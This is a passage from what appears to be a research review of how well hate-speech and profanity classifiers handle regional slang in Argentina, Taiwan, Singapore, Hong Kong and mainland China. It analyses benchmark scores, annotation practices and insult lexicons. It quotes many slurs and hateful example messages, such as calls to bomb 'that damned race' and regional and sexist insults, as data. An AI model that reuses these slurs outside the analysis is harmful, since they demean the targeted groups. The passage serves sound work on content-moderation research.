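| Women | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| LGBTI people | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Racism | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Published macro-F1 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

Some of the published averages don't match the category scores (BETO's four scores without regionalisms average 0.44, not the published 0.48), but the direction of the result is the same either way.

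Pérez, Miguel and Cotik suggest that local slurs make hate easier to detect. *Planero*, a contemptuous word for someone on welfare, conveys both the target and the contempt, so the model has little left to infer. The pattern across categories fits this explanation. The scores differ most for messages that attacked the poor and messages that attacked women, and regionalisms appeared in 71% and 62% of these respectively, often as slurs such as *villero*, *trola* or *yegua* ("mare").

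BETO's score for racism is the main exception, at 0.70 with regionalisms and 0.76 without. The pandemic may be the reason, because much of the racism in the data is aimed at Chinese people, in Spanish that speakers in any country would understand. One reply, for example, called for bombs on "that damned race". BETO had plenty of labelled examples like this to learn from.

### The effect of prevalence on F1

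Messages with regionalisms were also more often hateful (16%, against 9% of all messages). That raises F1 even if the detector is no better at telling hateful messages from harmless ones. When hateful messages are more common, the same error rate on harmless messages produces fewer false alarms for each hateful message found, so precision goes up.

If *p* is the share of messages that are hateful, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of harmless messages that the detector wrongly flags, then:

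F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *pr* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose a detector finds 56% of hateful messages, as BETO does, and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, wherever the messages come from. Its F1 is 0.64 when 9% of messages are hateful and 0.67 when 16% are. The higher share of hateful messages alone adds about three points, compared with BETO's gap of twelve.

This comparison makes the slur explanation look stronger than it should, because the 9% includes the messages with regionalisms. The rate among the others must be lower. If half of the 479 hateful messages contained a regionalism, about 1,500 messages would contain one (240 is 16% of 1,500). Of the remaining 4,170 or so, 239, or 5.7%, would be hateful.

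| Messages | Share hateful | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With regionalisms | 16% | 84% | 56% | 0.67 |
| All | 9% | 73% | 56% | 0.64 |
| Without regionalisms (estimate) | 5.7% | 63% | 56% | 0.59 |

Prevalence alone could then account for about eight of the twelve points.

The effect can be even larger within a single category. On the same assumption, about 54 of the 76 attacks on the poor are among the 1,500 messages with regionalisms (3.6%) and 22 are among the other 4,170 (0.5%). A detector that caught half of the attacks and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the other messages in each group would score 0.61 on the first group and 0.41 on the second. BETO scored 0.67 and 0.30, so the difference in prevalence could explain more than half of that gap, and the lower score is based on only about 22 attacks.

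Local slurs may still help the models detect hate speech. Reporting recall and false alarm rates separately for each group would show whether they do, since neither depends on how common hate speech is. The current results are better evidence that regionalisms don't make these models fail than that they make the task easier.

Pérez, Miguel and Cotik call the word list very basic, and it can't have covered every slang word or odd spelling. Messages whose slang wasn't on the list went into the group "without regionalisms". If the models failed on those messages, the failures lowered that group's score instead of the score of the group with regionalisms.

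The models also had help with Argentine slang. BETO was trained on Argentine replies to the same outlets, under stories that the dataset's creators chose partly because slurs like *trolo* appeared in the replies. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector trained on Spanish from Madrid would do. Two of the worked examples in the prompt explained that *trola* means "prostitute" and that *grones* is *negros* reversed, so the language models didn't have to know either word.

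### Slang the models misread

In some of the published examples, the models correctly interpreted slang that the prompt didn't explain. GPT-3.5 recognised *pingo*, a word for a horse, as slang for a penis. When a reply about Chinese people used *morfar* and *garchar* ("to fuck"), both GPT-3.5 and Mixtral correctly labelled it racist.

GPT-3.5 and Mixtral both misinterpreted the word *gaver* in a reply to a story about a British woman who went to Peru for ten days and stayed for love. The reply credited the Peruvian's *gaver*, which the researchers count as a sexist remark about her motives. GPT-3.5 interpreted the word as a vulgar term aimed at Peruvians, Mixtral interpreted it as a slur meaning Peruvians, and both labelled the reply "racism". This counted as two errors, a false alarm for racism and a miss for hatred of women, but it would have counted as correct in a test that asked only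 whether the reply was hateful.

*Huevos* ("eggs") can mean testicles and hence courage. Several replies used it about Mara Gómez, the first trans footballer in Argentina's professional women's league. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral both flagged a reply urging her to show some *huevos*, but they classed another, which said she would bring the team goals and plenty of *huevos*, as praise for her football. The researchers consider that reply hateful too, because they read it as a dig at her body.

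Both models made mistakes even without slang. Mapuche people were resisting eviction from a piece of land, and one reply said sarcastically that the millionaire squatters would not have to leave theirs. Both models wrongly labelled the reply racist towards the Mapuche.

The researchers picked these examples and were the only judges of the models' explanations, so the examples can't show how often each kind of mistake occurs.

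### Regional vocabulary in 21 countries

GPT-3.5 and Mixtral are old models, and newer ones handle regional Spanish better. *It's the same but not the same* (Mayor-Rocher et al., 2025) tested nine models on 30 multiple-choice questions about Rioplatense Spanish. GPT-4o got 28 right, including all ten vocabulary questions. Several small models got eight or nine of the vocabulary questions wrong.

*Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (Kawasaki, 2026) reports a much larger test. It used VARILEX, a database in which local linguists have marked the usual words for 934 concepts in each country. For "car", Spain has only *coche*, while Argentina has *auto*, *automóvil* and *coche*. Kawasaki told each of ten models that it came from a given country and asked it two sets of questions about that country's vocabulary. The first set had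 10,164 yes-or-no questions, each about a single word. The second had 16,637 questions, each of which listed the possible words and asked for all the usual ones.

The yes-or-no answers got an F1 score, for which random guessing would give 0.5. For the lists, Kawasaki divided the number of words that the model and the linguists had both chosen by the number that either had chosen, then corrected for luck:

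adjusted score = (overlap − overlap expected by chance) / (1 − overlap expected by chance)

The database lists six words for "car". If a model chose *auto* and *carro* for Argentina, it and the linguists would have chosen four different words between them and agreed on one, an overlap of 0.25. Kawasaki's formula gives the same overlap for two random picks, so the adjusted score is 0. Choosing *auto* and *coche* would give an overlap of 0.67 and an adjusted score of 0.56.

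GPT-4o scored highest on the lists, at 0.346, and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had the highest yes-or-no F1, at 0.696. The table gives both models' scores for five countries, along with each country's share of a large corpus of Spanish.

| Country | Text (billions of word fragments) | GPT-4o, yes or no | Gemini, yes or no | GPT-4o, lists | Gemini, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 48.8 | 0.799 | 0.778 | 0.498 | 0.503 |
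| Argentina | 12.8 | 0.737 | 0.713 | 0.456 | 0.456 |
| Mexico | 10.8 | 0.739 | 0.743 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Uruguay | 1.2 | 0.725 | 0.720 | 0.376 | 0.370 |
| Chile | 6.6 | 0.406 | 0.465 | 0.152 | 0.152 |

Spain scored highest for eight of the ten models on yes-or-no questions and for nine on the lists. Argentina had the second-highest average on the lists. Uruguay had a tenth as much text as Argentina but scored nearly as well on yes-or-no questions, perhaps because the two countries share so many words. It fell further behind Argentina on the lists.

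Every model scored lowest for Chile on the lists. Kawasaki links this to the distance between Chilean vocabulary and Spain's rather than to a shortage of text, since Chile has more text than most countries. But by the same measure, Colombia and Costa Rica are further from Spain, and GPT-4o scored about twice as high for both. All ten models, strong and weak, scored between 0.125 and 0.152 for Chile, which looks more like a fault in the Chilean labels than a gap in the models' knowledge. Kawasaki accepts that errors in the database may explain some of the differences between countries.

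The yes-or-no scores may also understate how much regional vocabulary a model has learned. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" to about 99% of the questions and got an F1 of 0.029, possibly because the questions implied that it came from Argentina or had habits of speech. On the lists it scored 0.259, well above a simple baseline's 0.137, so it had learned some regional vocabulary. The test also left out the largest recent models, which have probably learned more.

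### Knowing a word and judging an insult

None of this measures whether a model can tell that a word is offensive. Words like *auto* are usually neutral, so a model can score well on them without judging the speaker's attitude. To interpret *atorrante*, a model has to know that Argentines use the word and that it can be affectionate or contemptuous, then decide which the writer meant.

A better test would ask a model what the slang in a message means and then, separately, whether the message is hateful. A model that gets the meaning wrong needs a glossary or more local text, but if it understands the word and still misjudges it, context or labelled examples are needed instead. *Gaver* needs a glossary entry. A definition of *huevos* would probably not have helped, because GPT-3.5 recognized the word well enough to flag it in one reply about Gómez, yet let it pass in another.

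## Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore: Hokkien and Cantonese swear words

A glossary only helps if the software can find the word in it, and many Hokkien swear words have no settled spelling. People in Taiwan and Singapore write them by ear and mix them into Mandarin or English sentences. A tool made for standard Mandarin then receives characters that make no sense together in Mandarin, or Latin letters that aren't Mandarin.

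Researchers in Taiwan built a dataset in which students marked each swear word. In Singapore, a government team trained a small classifier on local forum comments, using written rules for what counts as abuse. Hong Kong has no comparable project for Cantonese.

### One curse, several spellings

The Taiwanese insult 機車 comes from a Hokkien curse that has several spellings. Taiwanese often write the curse as 雞掰, while Singaporeans write *chee bai* or use *ccb*, which abbreviates a longer curse containing it.

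*TOCP* (Yang and Lin, 2020) gives an example from PTT, a Taiwanese bulletin board. Someone posted about a cheap university lunchbox under the title "Terrifying!", and another user replied 悚三小, roughly "Why the hell is it terrifying?" The last two characters mean "three" and "small" in Mandarin, but here they spell a Hokkien phrase.

Yang and Lin call Hokkien "Taiwanese", as many people in Taiwan do. They write that its profanity has no formal written form yet and that people transliterate it in many ways. They list this among the main difficulties of processing Chinese profanity, along with users' habit of swapping in similar-sounding characters to get past filters. Both habits give a detector similar input, although a person who writes 三小 may not be trying to hide anything.

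### TOCP: marking swear words in Taiwanese chat

Yang and Lin searched Google for PTT posts containing known swear words and recorded the chat of 17 streamers on Twitch, a live video platform used mostly for games. They collected just over two million sentences, and 54,887 of them contained a word or character from their list. They grouped these by swear word and drew 16,450 at random from the groups.

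The researchers found no crowdsourcing site with enough native speakers from Taiwan, so they had ten undergraduates mark the exact characters of each profane expression and suggest a milder wording. When two annotators disagreed, the researchers kept the answer they thought more correct. They report no agreement score.

The students found 17,578 profane expressions in 14,285 sentences. The remaining 2,165 sentences (13%) contained a listed word or character but no profanity. For example, 幹 means "fuck" but also appears in 樹幹 ("tree trunk").

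Some profanity in the dataset follows the pattern "your mother's", in which "mother" can be replaced by another person, such as 老師 ("teacher"). Since a word list can't ban the word for "teacher", a rule can look for "your teacher's" instead, but it may also flag an innocent phrase like "your teacher's book".

The detector labels each character in a sentence as the beginning of a swear word, inside one or outside one. In 他是個機歪的人 ("He's a pain in the ass"), it should label 機 as the beginning and 歪 as inside. A detection counts as correct only if it matches the students' marking exactly, so missing even one character of the swear word makes it wrong.

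The researchers compared hand-written rules with neural networks that started from different representations of the characters. A representation is a set of numbers learned from the text in which a character appears.

| System | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 hand-written rules | 80.7% | 78.5% | 79.6 |
| Network with Google's representations, learned from news | 76.5% | 74.5% | 75.5 |
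| Network that learned only from the labelled sentences | 85.5% | 82.2% | 83.8 |
| Network with representations learned from PTT | 85.7% | 83.7% | 84.7 |
| The same, with sets of swear words and related terms | 87.5% | 85.3% | 86.4 |

The best F1 was 86.37. Using representations learned from news gave worse results than using none, probably because news contains so little swearing. Adding the word sets to the PTT version raised F1 by 1.7 points, so a local lexicon helped slightly even when the model already had local text.

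Dividing sentences into words first did much more harm. A network that worked on whole words scored 66.9, while the same design working on characters scored 83.8. Software that divides Chinese text into words often fails on words outside its vocabulary, and an improvised spelling is unlikely to be in it.

Yang and Lin also gave the network each character's Mandarin pronunciation, so it could connect characters that sound alike. This raised F1 by 0.9 points when the network had no word sets, but brought no gain when it had both the word sets and a dictionary of common terms.

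The second task was to replace each swear word with something milder. In one example, 機歪 becomes 機車, which fits the history of 機車 as a softened form. Other replacements depend on context. 屌 ("cock") can mean "awesome" as praise, but in 沒人屌你 ("Nobody cares about you") it means "pay attention to".

The best system used the word before the curse as context and got 77.32% of replacements right. The figure was 74.8% without context and 71.1% for the hand-written rules. Each expression has only one suggested replacement, so the scoring probably counted other acceptable wordings as errors.

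These scores don't show how well the system finds unfamiliar curses, because every sentence contained an expression the researchers already knew to search for. Yang and Lin also don't give a separate score for Hokkien. The hand-written rules didn't cover 1,087 expressions (6%) because they were too varied and too rare, and the paper doesn't say how many were Hokkien.

*TOCP* labels profanity whether or not it is abusive, so a comment that calls finance 好屌 ("so awesome") is labelled the same way as an insult. A moderator could use the detector to mask swear words in a children's chatroom, but it can't separate friendly from hostile swearing the way the two Chilean profanity labels do.

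### Newer tests from Taiwan

Recent Taiwanese work focuses on harmful requests to chatbots, and swearing is a small part of it. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's moderation model, on 665 Taiwanese texts. The model missed 58 of the 133 unsafe ones. One of those it missed was a question about how to have sex with a girl, which used a crude Hokkien verb spelled with Mandarin characters chosen for their sound. The first character, 修, ordinarily means "repair".

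About 69% of the misses were in the style of a "gossip question", a PTT convention of asking rhetorical questions to provoke or insult. In one, the writer asks how many years it will take for gay people to die out now that they can marry. The question contains no profanity, so a list of Hokkien curses wouldn't catch it.

The researchers then trained Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 texts from PTT and from conversations with a Taiwanese chatbot, including some unsafe prompts that another model had written.

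| Model | Unsafe texts missed (of 133) | Harmless texts flagged (of 532) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 58 | 14 | 0.676 |
| TWGuard | 8 | 1 | 0.965 |

The improvement is large, but the test was probably too easy. Chu and colleagues drew their harmless examples from texts that Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation tool had scored low, apparently without having people check them. Much harmless swearing would score higher and be excluded, so a single false alarm is weak evidence of how TWGuard handles banter between friends. A Hokkien curse that both tools missed could also have entered the data as harmless, and TWGuard would then be marked correct for missing it too.

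A Taiwanese test of slurs shows more clearly how general tools perform. For *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts about scams, illegal financial advice, false medical claims, politics, and hostility towards women and social groups. The local slurs include 番仔, a Hokkien insult for Indigenous people. The table compares Granite Guardian 3.3, IBM's general safety model, with Breeze Guard, which the researchers built for Taiwan. Breeze Guard's scores are for the version that reasons before answering.

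| Category | Granite Guardian, F1 | Breeze Guard, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender discrimination | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Hatred of ethnic and social groups | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Scams | 0.18 | 0.93 |

The general model was nearly as good as the local one on slurs and stereotypes, and local training helped far more with scams. However, each category has only about 33 harmful prompts, and some of the harmless prompts paired with them don't contain the sensitive word. One harmful prompt calls a person who haggles over a small sum "so Hakka", after an ethnic group that others stereotype as stingy. Its harmless partner doesn't mention the Hakka, so a model could get both right just by flagging any mention of the group.

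The benchmark has no category for profanity, and Hsu and colleagues leave sentences that mix Mandarin with Hokkien or Hakka to future work. An earlier dataset from Dcard, a Taiwanese social forum, can't make up for these omissions because *Extending the Pre-Training of BLOOM for Improved Support of Traditional Chinese* (2023) used Perspective to measure toxicity. Any local curse that Perspective missed would count as harmless.

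### LionGuard 2: local comments and local rules

Singaporeans often write in Singlish, an English-based language with words from Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that Singapore's government uses to check the inputs and outputs of its AI services. It covers English (including Singlish), Chinese, Malay and, less reliably, Tamil.

The system uses a general OpenAI model to turn each message into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. A much smaller network (3.2 megabytes) then classifies the message using those numbers. Only the smaller network needs training, which takes less than two minutes on an ordinary processor.

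Of the 26,207 texts in the training set, 20,333 are comments from Singaporean forums, 2,098 are comments that GPT-4o-mini rewrote as requests to a chatbot, and 3,776 come from public English datasets. Almost none are wholly in Chinese, so the classifier relies on OpenAI's model to turn a Chinese insult into numbers similar to those for a Singlish one.

The team also used language models to label the texts. It compared six models with six people on 50 examples and chose the three that agreed best with the people. Those three labelled every text, and the team discarded any text on which they disagreed. The models' instructions included a glossary of Singlish and definitions of six kinds of harm: hatred, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm and other misconduct.

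One rule in the labelling instructions covers swearing that isn't aimed at anyone. The example is "wah knn - today so hot", where *knn* is a Hokkien-derived curse. Because the speaker is cursing the weather, labellers should mark it as "not socially accepted", the milder level of misconduct, rather than as an insult.

The message still counts as unsafe, so an operator who uses only the overall safe-or-unsafe score would block this complaint about the heat along with real abuse. Ignoring the "not socially accepted" category would let the complaint through, but that category also covers a proposal to bully a girl online until she leaves school. A separate category for profanity that isn't aimed at anyone would solve this problem.

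Even with such a category, the classifier might not apply the rule well. On the team's main benchmark, its F1 was 56.1 for insults and 45.9 for "not socially accepted" content. Tan and colleagues give no separate results for curses that aren't aimed at anyone.

### How good are the scores?

The same team describes that benchmark, RabakBench, in *Lost in Localization*. RabakBench has 1,341 Singlish texts, which GPT-4o mini translated into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The Chinese part therefore contains translated Singlish, not messages Singaporeans wrote in Chinese.

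For another test, native speakers wrote 117 messages in Chinese, some borderline or deliberately tricky. The table compares LionGuard 2 with general moderation tools on both tests. The last row is calculated from the share of unsafe texts in each test.

| Tool | RabakBench Singlish, F1 | RabakBench Chinese, F1 | Native speakers' Chinese, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 78.4 or 87.8 | 85.5% |
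| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 69.6 | 21.1 | 22.2% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 66.2 | 81.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 66.1 | 53.8% |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 62.5 | 74.0 | 59.8% |
| Flagging everything | about 87 | about 87 | 83.8% |

The published tables are inconsistent about which of LionGuard 2's two scores is for Chinese and which is for Malay, but either would put it ahead of the other tools.

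On RabakBench, a program that flagged every message would also beat the other tools and come close to LionGuard 2. About 77% of the texts are unsafe, so flagging all of them gives perfect recall and about 77% precision. Missing abuse lowers a tool's score much more than blocking harmless messages does. On the native speakers' messages, LionGuard 2 was right on 100, Azure on 95, and flagging everything on 98. Only 19 of those messages were safe, far too few to measure false alarms.

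RabakBench favours LionGuard 2 in two other ways. The same three language models labelled both the benchmark and LionGuard 2's training data, so the classifier may have learned their labelling patterns. The benchmark also includes some texts because moderation tools such as OpenAI's and Azure's misclassified them.

The team's own test set is more informative. It contains 13,307 Singaporean texts, about half of them real comments and the rest rewritten as chatbot requests. LionGuard 2 scored 77.0, AWS 57.1 and OpenAI 54.7. The texts come from a different period than the training data, but the language models again labeled them.

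The best evidence for training on local data is a comparison in which only the training texts changed. The classifier had an average F1 of 80.3 when trained on Singaporean comments alone, 45.3 when trained on public English datasets alone, and 81.5 when trained on both.

In a test that added random typing errors, changes of case and extra punctuation, LionGuard 2's F1 on Singlish fell only from 87.1 to 85.6, while OpenAI's fell from 64.0 to 52.2. But random errors poorly represent how people improvise Hokkien spellings. Someone who writes *ccb* is deliberately abbreviating *chao chee bai* and leaving out most of its letters. A fairer test would replace each Hokkien curse with other spellings that Singaporeans use.

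### Hong Kong has the language but not the test

There appears to be no reliable test of how well detectors handle Cantonese profanity in Hong Kong. Meta's team left Cantonese out of its check of word-list matches. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by several governments' AI institutes that included Cantonese, but it covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

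People in Hong Kong write formal text in standard Chinese, which resembles Mandarin, and use written Cantonese mostly in messages and on social media. *HKCanto-Eval* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds that Cantonese has long been stigmatized as informal or vulgar. A detector trained on formal Hong Kong text would therefore get few examples of the language people swear in.

Labels on existing data can also mislead. *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025) examined the text prompts in the section of the FLEURS speech dataset labelled as Hong Kong Cantonese. About 90% were in standard written Chinese, and none were in Cantonese. A classifier's high score on such data would not show that it can detect Cantonese swearing.

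Large language models seem to understand ordinary Cantonese. When Cheng and colleagues asked models to judge whether restaurant reviews and Facebook comments were positive, neutral or negative, GPT-4o got 79.7% right. But it got only 56% right on questions about Cantonese words that sound alike, and most other models did worse, partly because they relied on Mandarin pronunciation. Models could therefore miss a Cantonese curse that someone disguises with a similar-sounding character. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

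### What another community could reuse

Yang and Lin's method would transfer to Hong Kong more easily than their data would. Taiwan and Hong Kong both use Traditional characters, but Cantonese has its own swear words, so a local team would need new search terms, word sets and labelled sentences. Working character by character should help with Cantonese spellings that a dictionary lacks. It would help less in Singapore, where much of the Hokkien is written in Latin letters.

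A Hong Kong team could begin its word list with Lau, Chan and colleagues' *Words.hk*, a Cantonese dictionary dataset with usage tags and over 53,000 entries. Local speakers would have to add new slang and the spellings people use online.

The LionGuard 2 approach needs less hand labelling, and a team can change the rules and retrain with little effort. But it works only if the underlying general model already represents the language well. For example, LionGuard 2 was right on only 41% of the native speakers' Tamil messages. Adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil training data made its Tamil scores worse on all three benchmarks, perhaps because translation lost some of the abuse. Nobody has published a similar check for Cantonese.

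The rules would also need local decisions. LionGuard 2's instructions don't treat sexuality as a protected trait in Singapore, so they class a slur for gay men as an insult rather than hatred. Chu and colleagues describe the Taiwanese question about gay people dying out as identity-based hate. Both systems should flag such messages, but a platform that removes hate speech and only warns people about insults would treat the slur and the question differently.

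Adapting a classifier may take only a modest amount of data. When Chu and colleagues trained a version of TWGuard on just 1,078 examples, about half of them unsafe, its F1 was 0.956, against 0.965 for the full version. It flagged 1.7% of harmless texts, while the full version flagged 0.2%. For a Hong Kong version, some of the examples should be friendly or undirected curses that local people have marked as harmless, because the classifier can't learn from polite text that such curses are harmless.

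## Mainland China: giving a classifier an insult lexicon

A classifier can use a word list as one clue among many instead of flagging every match. *Facilitating Fine-grained Detection of Chinese Toxic Language* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on comments from mainland China with a lexicon of 1,032 insults. The lexicon clearly helped an older type of network but made little difference to two stronger models. Its insults are grouped by the people they attack, not by region.

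### ToxiCN and its labels

The dataset, ToxiCN, has 12,011 comments from Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, and Tieba, Baidu's collection of forums. The researchers searched for keywords about gender, race, region and LGBTQ people, then removed duplicates, advertisements and comments too short to mean anything. They also tried Weibo, but the site's filtering left too few comments on some topics.

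Annotators answered up to four questions about each comment.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is it toxic? | 6,461 yes, 5,550 no |
| If toxic, is it hate speech? | 5,645 hate speech, 816 general offence |
| Which group does the hate speech concern? (some concern several) | women or men 2,302, race 1,874, region 1,289, LGBTQ people 1,075 |
| How does the writer express it? | 2,737 explicit, 1,995 implicit, 913 reporting |

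Implicit hate speech includes irony and stereotypes. "Reporting" means describing or condemning discrimination without sharing the prejudice. These two indirect kinds make up 45% of the toxic comments. Counting reports as toxic is questionable, because a classifier trained on these labels may flag people who complain about abuse. The labels also have no category for harmless swearing, so "What the fuck! We actually lost!" counts as general offence, although it attacks nobody.

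The nine annotators came from five provinces and had all studied linguistics. At least three labelled each comment, and the majority decided the label. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.62 on whether a comment was toxic. They disagreed most about implicit hate speech, because some of them thought humorous comments were too mild to count. Agreement on the other three questions was higher, at 0.65 to 0.75, but the procedure may have raised it, because when annotators were outvoted on an earlier question, the team discarded their later answers and brought in new people.

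### Insults about a region

Henan, a populous province in central China, is a common target of regional hostility. One ToxiCN comment reads "My friend said Henan people often steal manhole covers". *STATE ToxiCN* (Bai, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to ToxiCN from the same university, traces the stereotype to a twentieth-century incident in which some people from Henan stole manhole covers to sell. "Manhole cover" has since become an insult for anyone from the province.

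ToxiCN's regional category covers only insults about regions. Calling a person from Henan a manhole cover is one example, and the speaker can be from Beijing or Guangzhou. The category does not cover insults that people use in only one region, such as the Taiwanese 機車, which can apply to a person from anywhere. If someone cursed a bus driver with a word known only in Sichuan, annotators who recognised it would choose "general offence", and the label would not include the word's region.

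Reports make up 47% of the comments in the regional category, compared with 3% to 11% for the other three groups. A classifier trained on ToxiCN could therefore be especially likely to flag people from Henan who object to the manhole cover joke. The category may also include some hostility towards foreigners, because the search terms for region included "Africa" and "Southeast Asia" as well as "Beijing" and "Shanghai".

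A comment can be hostile to people from a region without using an insulting word. One comment claims that 400 points in the national college entrance exam will get a Beijing student into Tsinghua, one of the country's best universities. The claim is false, since the maximum score is 750, and it mocks Beijing students for having it easy. Every model Lu and colleagues tested missed it, and an insult lexicon would not have helped.

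### Building the lexicon

The researchers began with two existing lists, Hatebase and a Chinese lexicon of sexist terms. They searched the comments for these words, added other swear words from the comments they found, and searched again. During the main labelling, they added rarer swear words and implicit insults such as 小仙女 ("little fairy"), which can be a compliment or a sarcastic word for a woman. They sorted the list into five groups: sexist, racist, regional, anti-LGBTQ and general swear words.

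Their counts make it possible to work out how each version would perform as a blocklist on all 12,011 comments.

| List | Comments flagged | Toxic | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the main labelling | 3,474 | 3,166 | 91% | 49% |
| Final lexicon | 5,493 | 4,331 | 79% | 67% |
| Extra matches from the later additions | 2,019 | 1,165 | 58% | – |

The terms added later found many more toxic comments, but 42% of their matches were false alarms. Most moderators would find that too many to block comments automatically. A match still makes a comment more likely to be toxic, because 58% of the matches were toxic, compared with 39% of all the comments the earlier list had missed.

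These figures are better than the lexicon would achieve on new comments, because the researchers took many of its terms from the same dataset. Most comments that matched the early list also went straight into the explicit categories, so the list probably influenced some of the labels.

### Toxic Knowledge Enhancement

Lu and colleagues' method, Toxic Knowledge Enhancement (TKE), gives the classifier information about which parts of a comment match the lexicon. The classifier still determines the final label.

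As in other classifiers, each token (in Chinese, usually a single character) starts as a vector, or list of numbers. The program then checks whether the token belongs to a listed insult. There are six further vectors, one for each of the five groups of insults and one for tokens that aren't part of any. These start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The program adds the matching one to the token's own vector:

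*w′ᵢ* = *wᵢ* + λ*tᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the original vector for token *i*, *tᵢ* is the vector for its lexicon group, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much the lexicon counts. The classifier then processes the new vectors, *w′ᵢ*, as usual.

The annotators labelled one comment in the dataset, 小仙女的事你少管 ("Keep your nose out of the fairy's business"), as implicit hate speech against women. The lexicon lists 小仙女 as sexist, so 小, 仙 and 女 each get the "sexist" vector, and the other five characters get the "not an insult" vector.

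Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the vector for 仙 is (0.20, −0.10, 0.40) and the "sexist" vector is (0.60, 0.20, −0.40). If λ is 0.5, the new vector for 仙 is:

(0.20, −0.10, 0.40) + 0.5 × (0.60, 0.20, −0.40) = (0.50, 0.00, 0.20)

If λ is 0.01, the result is (0.206, −0.098, 0.396), which is almost the same as the original.

A blocklist that included 小仙女 would also flag a mother who calls her daughter a little fairy. TKE gives the mother's message the same "sexist" vector as an insult containing the word, but the classifier also processes the affectionate words around it and can still label the message harmless. Its training data includes both toxic and harmless comments that contain listed words, so it can learn that a match is only partial evidence of toxicity. The lexicon can therefore include ambiguous words that would cause too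 many false positives in a blocklist.

All the sexist terms share one vector, so the lexicon can't show that 小仙女 is less reliable evidence than an unmistakable slur. The classifier has to learn that from the words' own vectors and the labelled examples. Lu and colleagues also warn that TKE can easily create false associations. All their models wrongly flagged a harmless comment that mentioned a man's earlier post about being gay.

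### Scores with and without the lexicon

The researchers tried TKE with three models. BiLSTM, an older type of network, started from word vectors that stay the same in every sentence. BERT and RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, adjust each word's vector to its context. The table gives weighted F1 out of 100, which averages the F1 of each category in proportion to the category's size. Each score is the mean of five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

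| Task | Model | Without lexicon | With lexicon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic or not | BiLSTM | 72.9 (0.4) | 74.9 (0.4) | +2.0 |
| | BERT | 79.7 (0.2) | 80.0 (0.3) | +0.3 |
| | RoBERTa | 80.3 (0.3) | 80.6 (0.3) | +0.3 |
| Offence or hate speech | BiLSTM | 73.7 (0.5) | 73.6 (0.4) | −0.1 |
| | BERT | 77.3 (0.4) | 77.3 (0.2) | 0.0 |
| | RoBERTa | 77.3 (0.3) | 77.7 (0.4) | +0.4 |
| Group attacked | BiLSTM | 62.2 (0.5) | 62.8 (0.7) | +0.6 |
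| | BERT | 72.2 (0.4) | 72.6 (0.4) | +0.4 |
| | RoBERTa | 72.6 (0.5) | 73.0 (0.5) | +0.4 |
| Kind of expression | BiLSTM | 48.0 (1.0) | 53.5 (1.3) | +5.5 |
| | BERT | 55.3 (1.1) | 55.9 (0.9) | +0.6 |
| | RoBERTa | 55.8 (0.6) | 56.8 (0.4) | +1.0 |

Only three of the twelve changes are larger than the variation between runs: BiLSTM's gains on toxicity and on kind of expression, and RoBERTa's gain on kind of expression. Most of the others are positive, so the lexicon may have helped slightly there. Switching to a better model helped far more, since BERT without the lexicon beat BiLSTM with it on every task.

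The best value of λ was 0.5 for BiLSTM but only 0.01 for BERT and RoBERTa, which suggests that the stronger models gained little from the lexicon. They had probably learned many of the insults, or the contexts in which they appear, from their earlier training. Similarly, the slur flag in the Latin American competition didn't help the model that had already been trained on tweets.

Even the small gains may be overstated. The researchers chose the best models and settings by their scores on the test comments, and TKE gave them an extra setting to adjust. The lexicon also contains insults taken from those comments.

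Baidu's commercial moderation service scored 45.9 at separating toxic comments from harmless ones. It classified 53% of the comments correctly, about the same as a program that flagged everything. Lu and colleagues think it relies mainly on keywords. If so, its list must be much poorer than theirs, which would classify about 73% of the comments correctly if used as a plain blocklist.

### STATE ToxiCN and its slang lexicon

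STATE ToxiCN relabels 8,029 of the ToxiCN comments in more detail. Sixteen annotators from nine provinces marked who or what each comment was about, what the writer said about them, whether that was hateful, and which group it attacked. They also compiled a lexicon of 830 hateful slang terms.

Each entry in the lexicon has the term, the groups it usually attacks and a definition. The entry for 小仙女, for example, lists the group as "sexism" and defines the term as one people sometimes use for women they consider selfish, hypocritical or annoying. Definitions make the lexicon more useful to a large language model than a bare list, because the model can use them to judge whether the hateful sense fits.

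Bai and colleagues gave two models slang terms in context and asked them to explain the terms, without putting lexicon entries in the prompt. *Fine-Grained Chinese Hate Speech Understanding*, a later paper from the same group (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2025), describes training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the lexicon. To avoid testing the model on the comments used to build the lexicon, they used two other Chinese datasets, COLD for offensive language and CDial-Bias for social bias.

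| Training | COLD, F1 | CDial-Bias, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1 | 44.6 |
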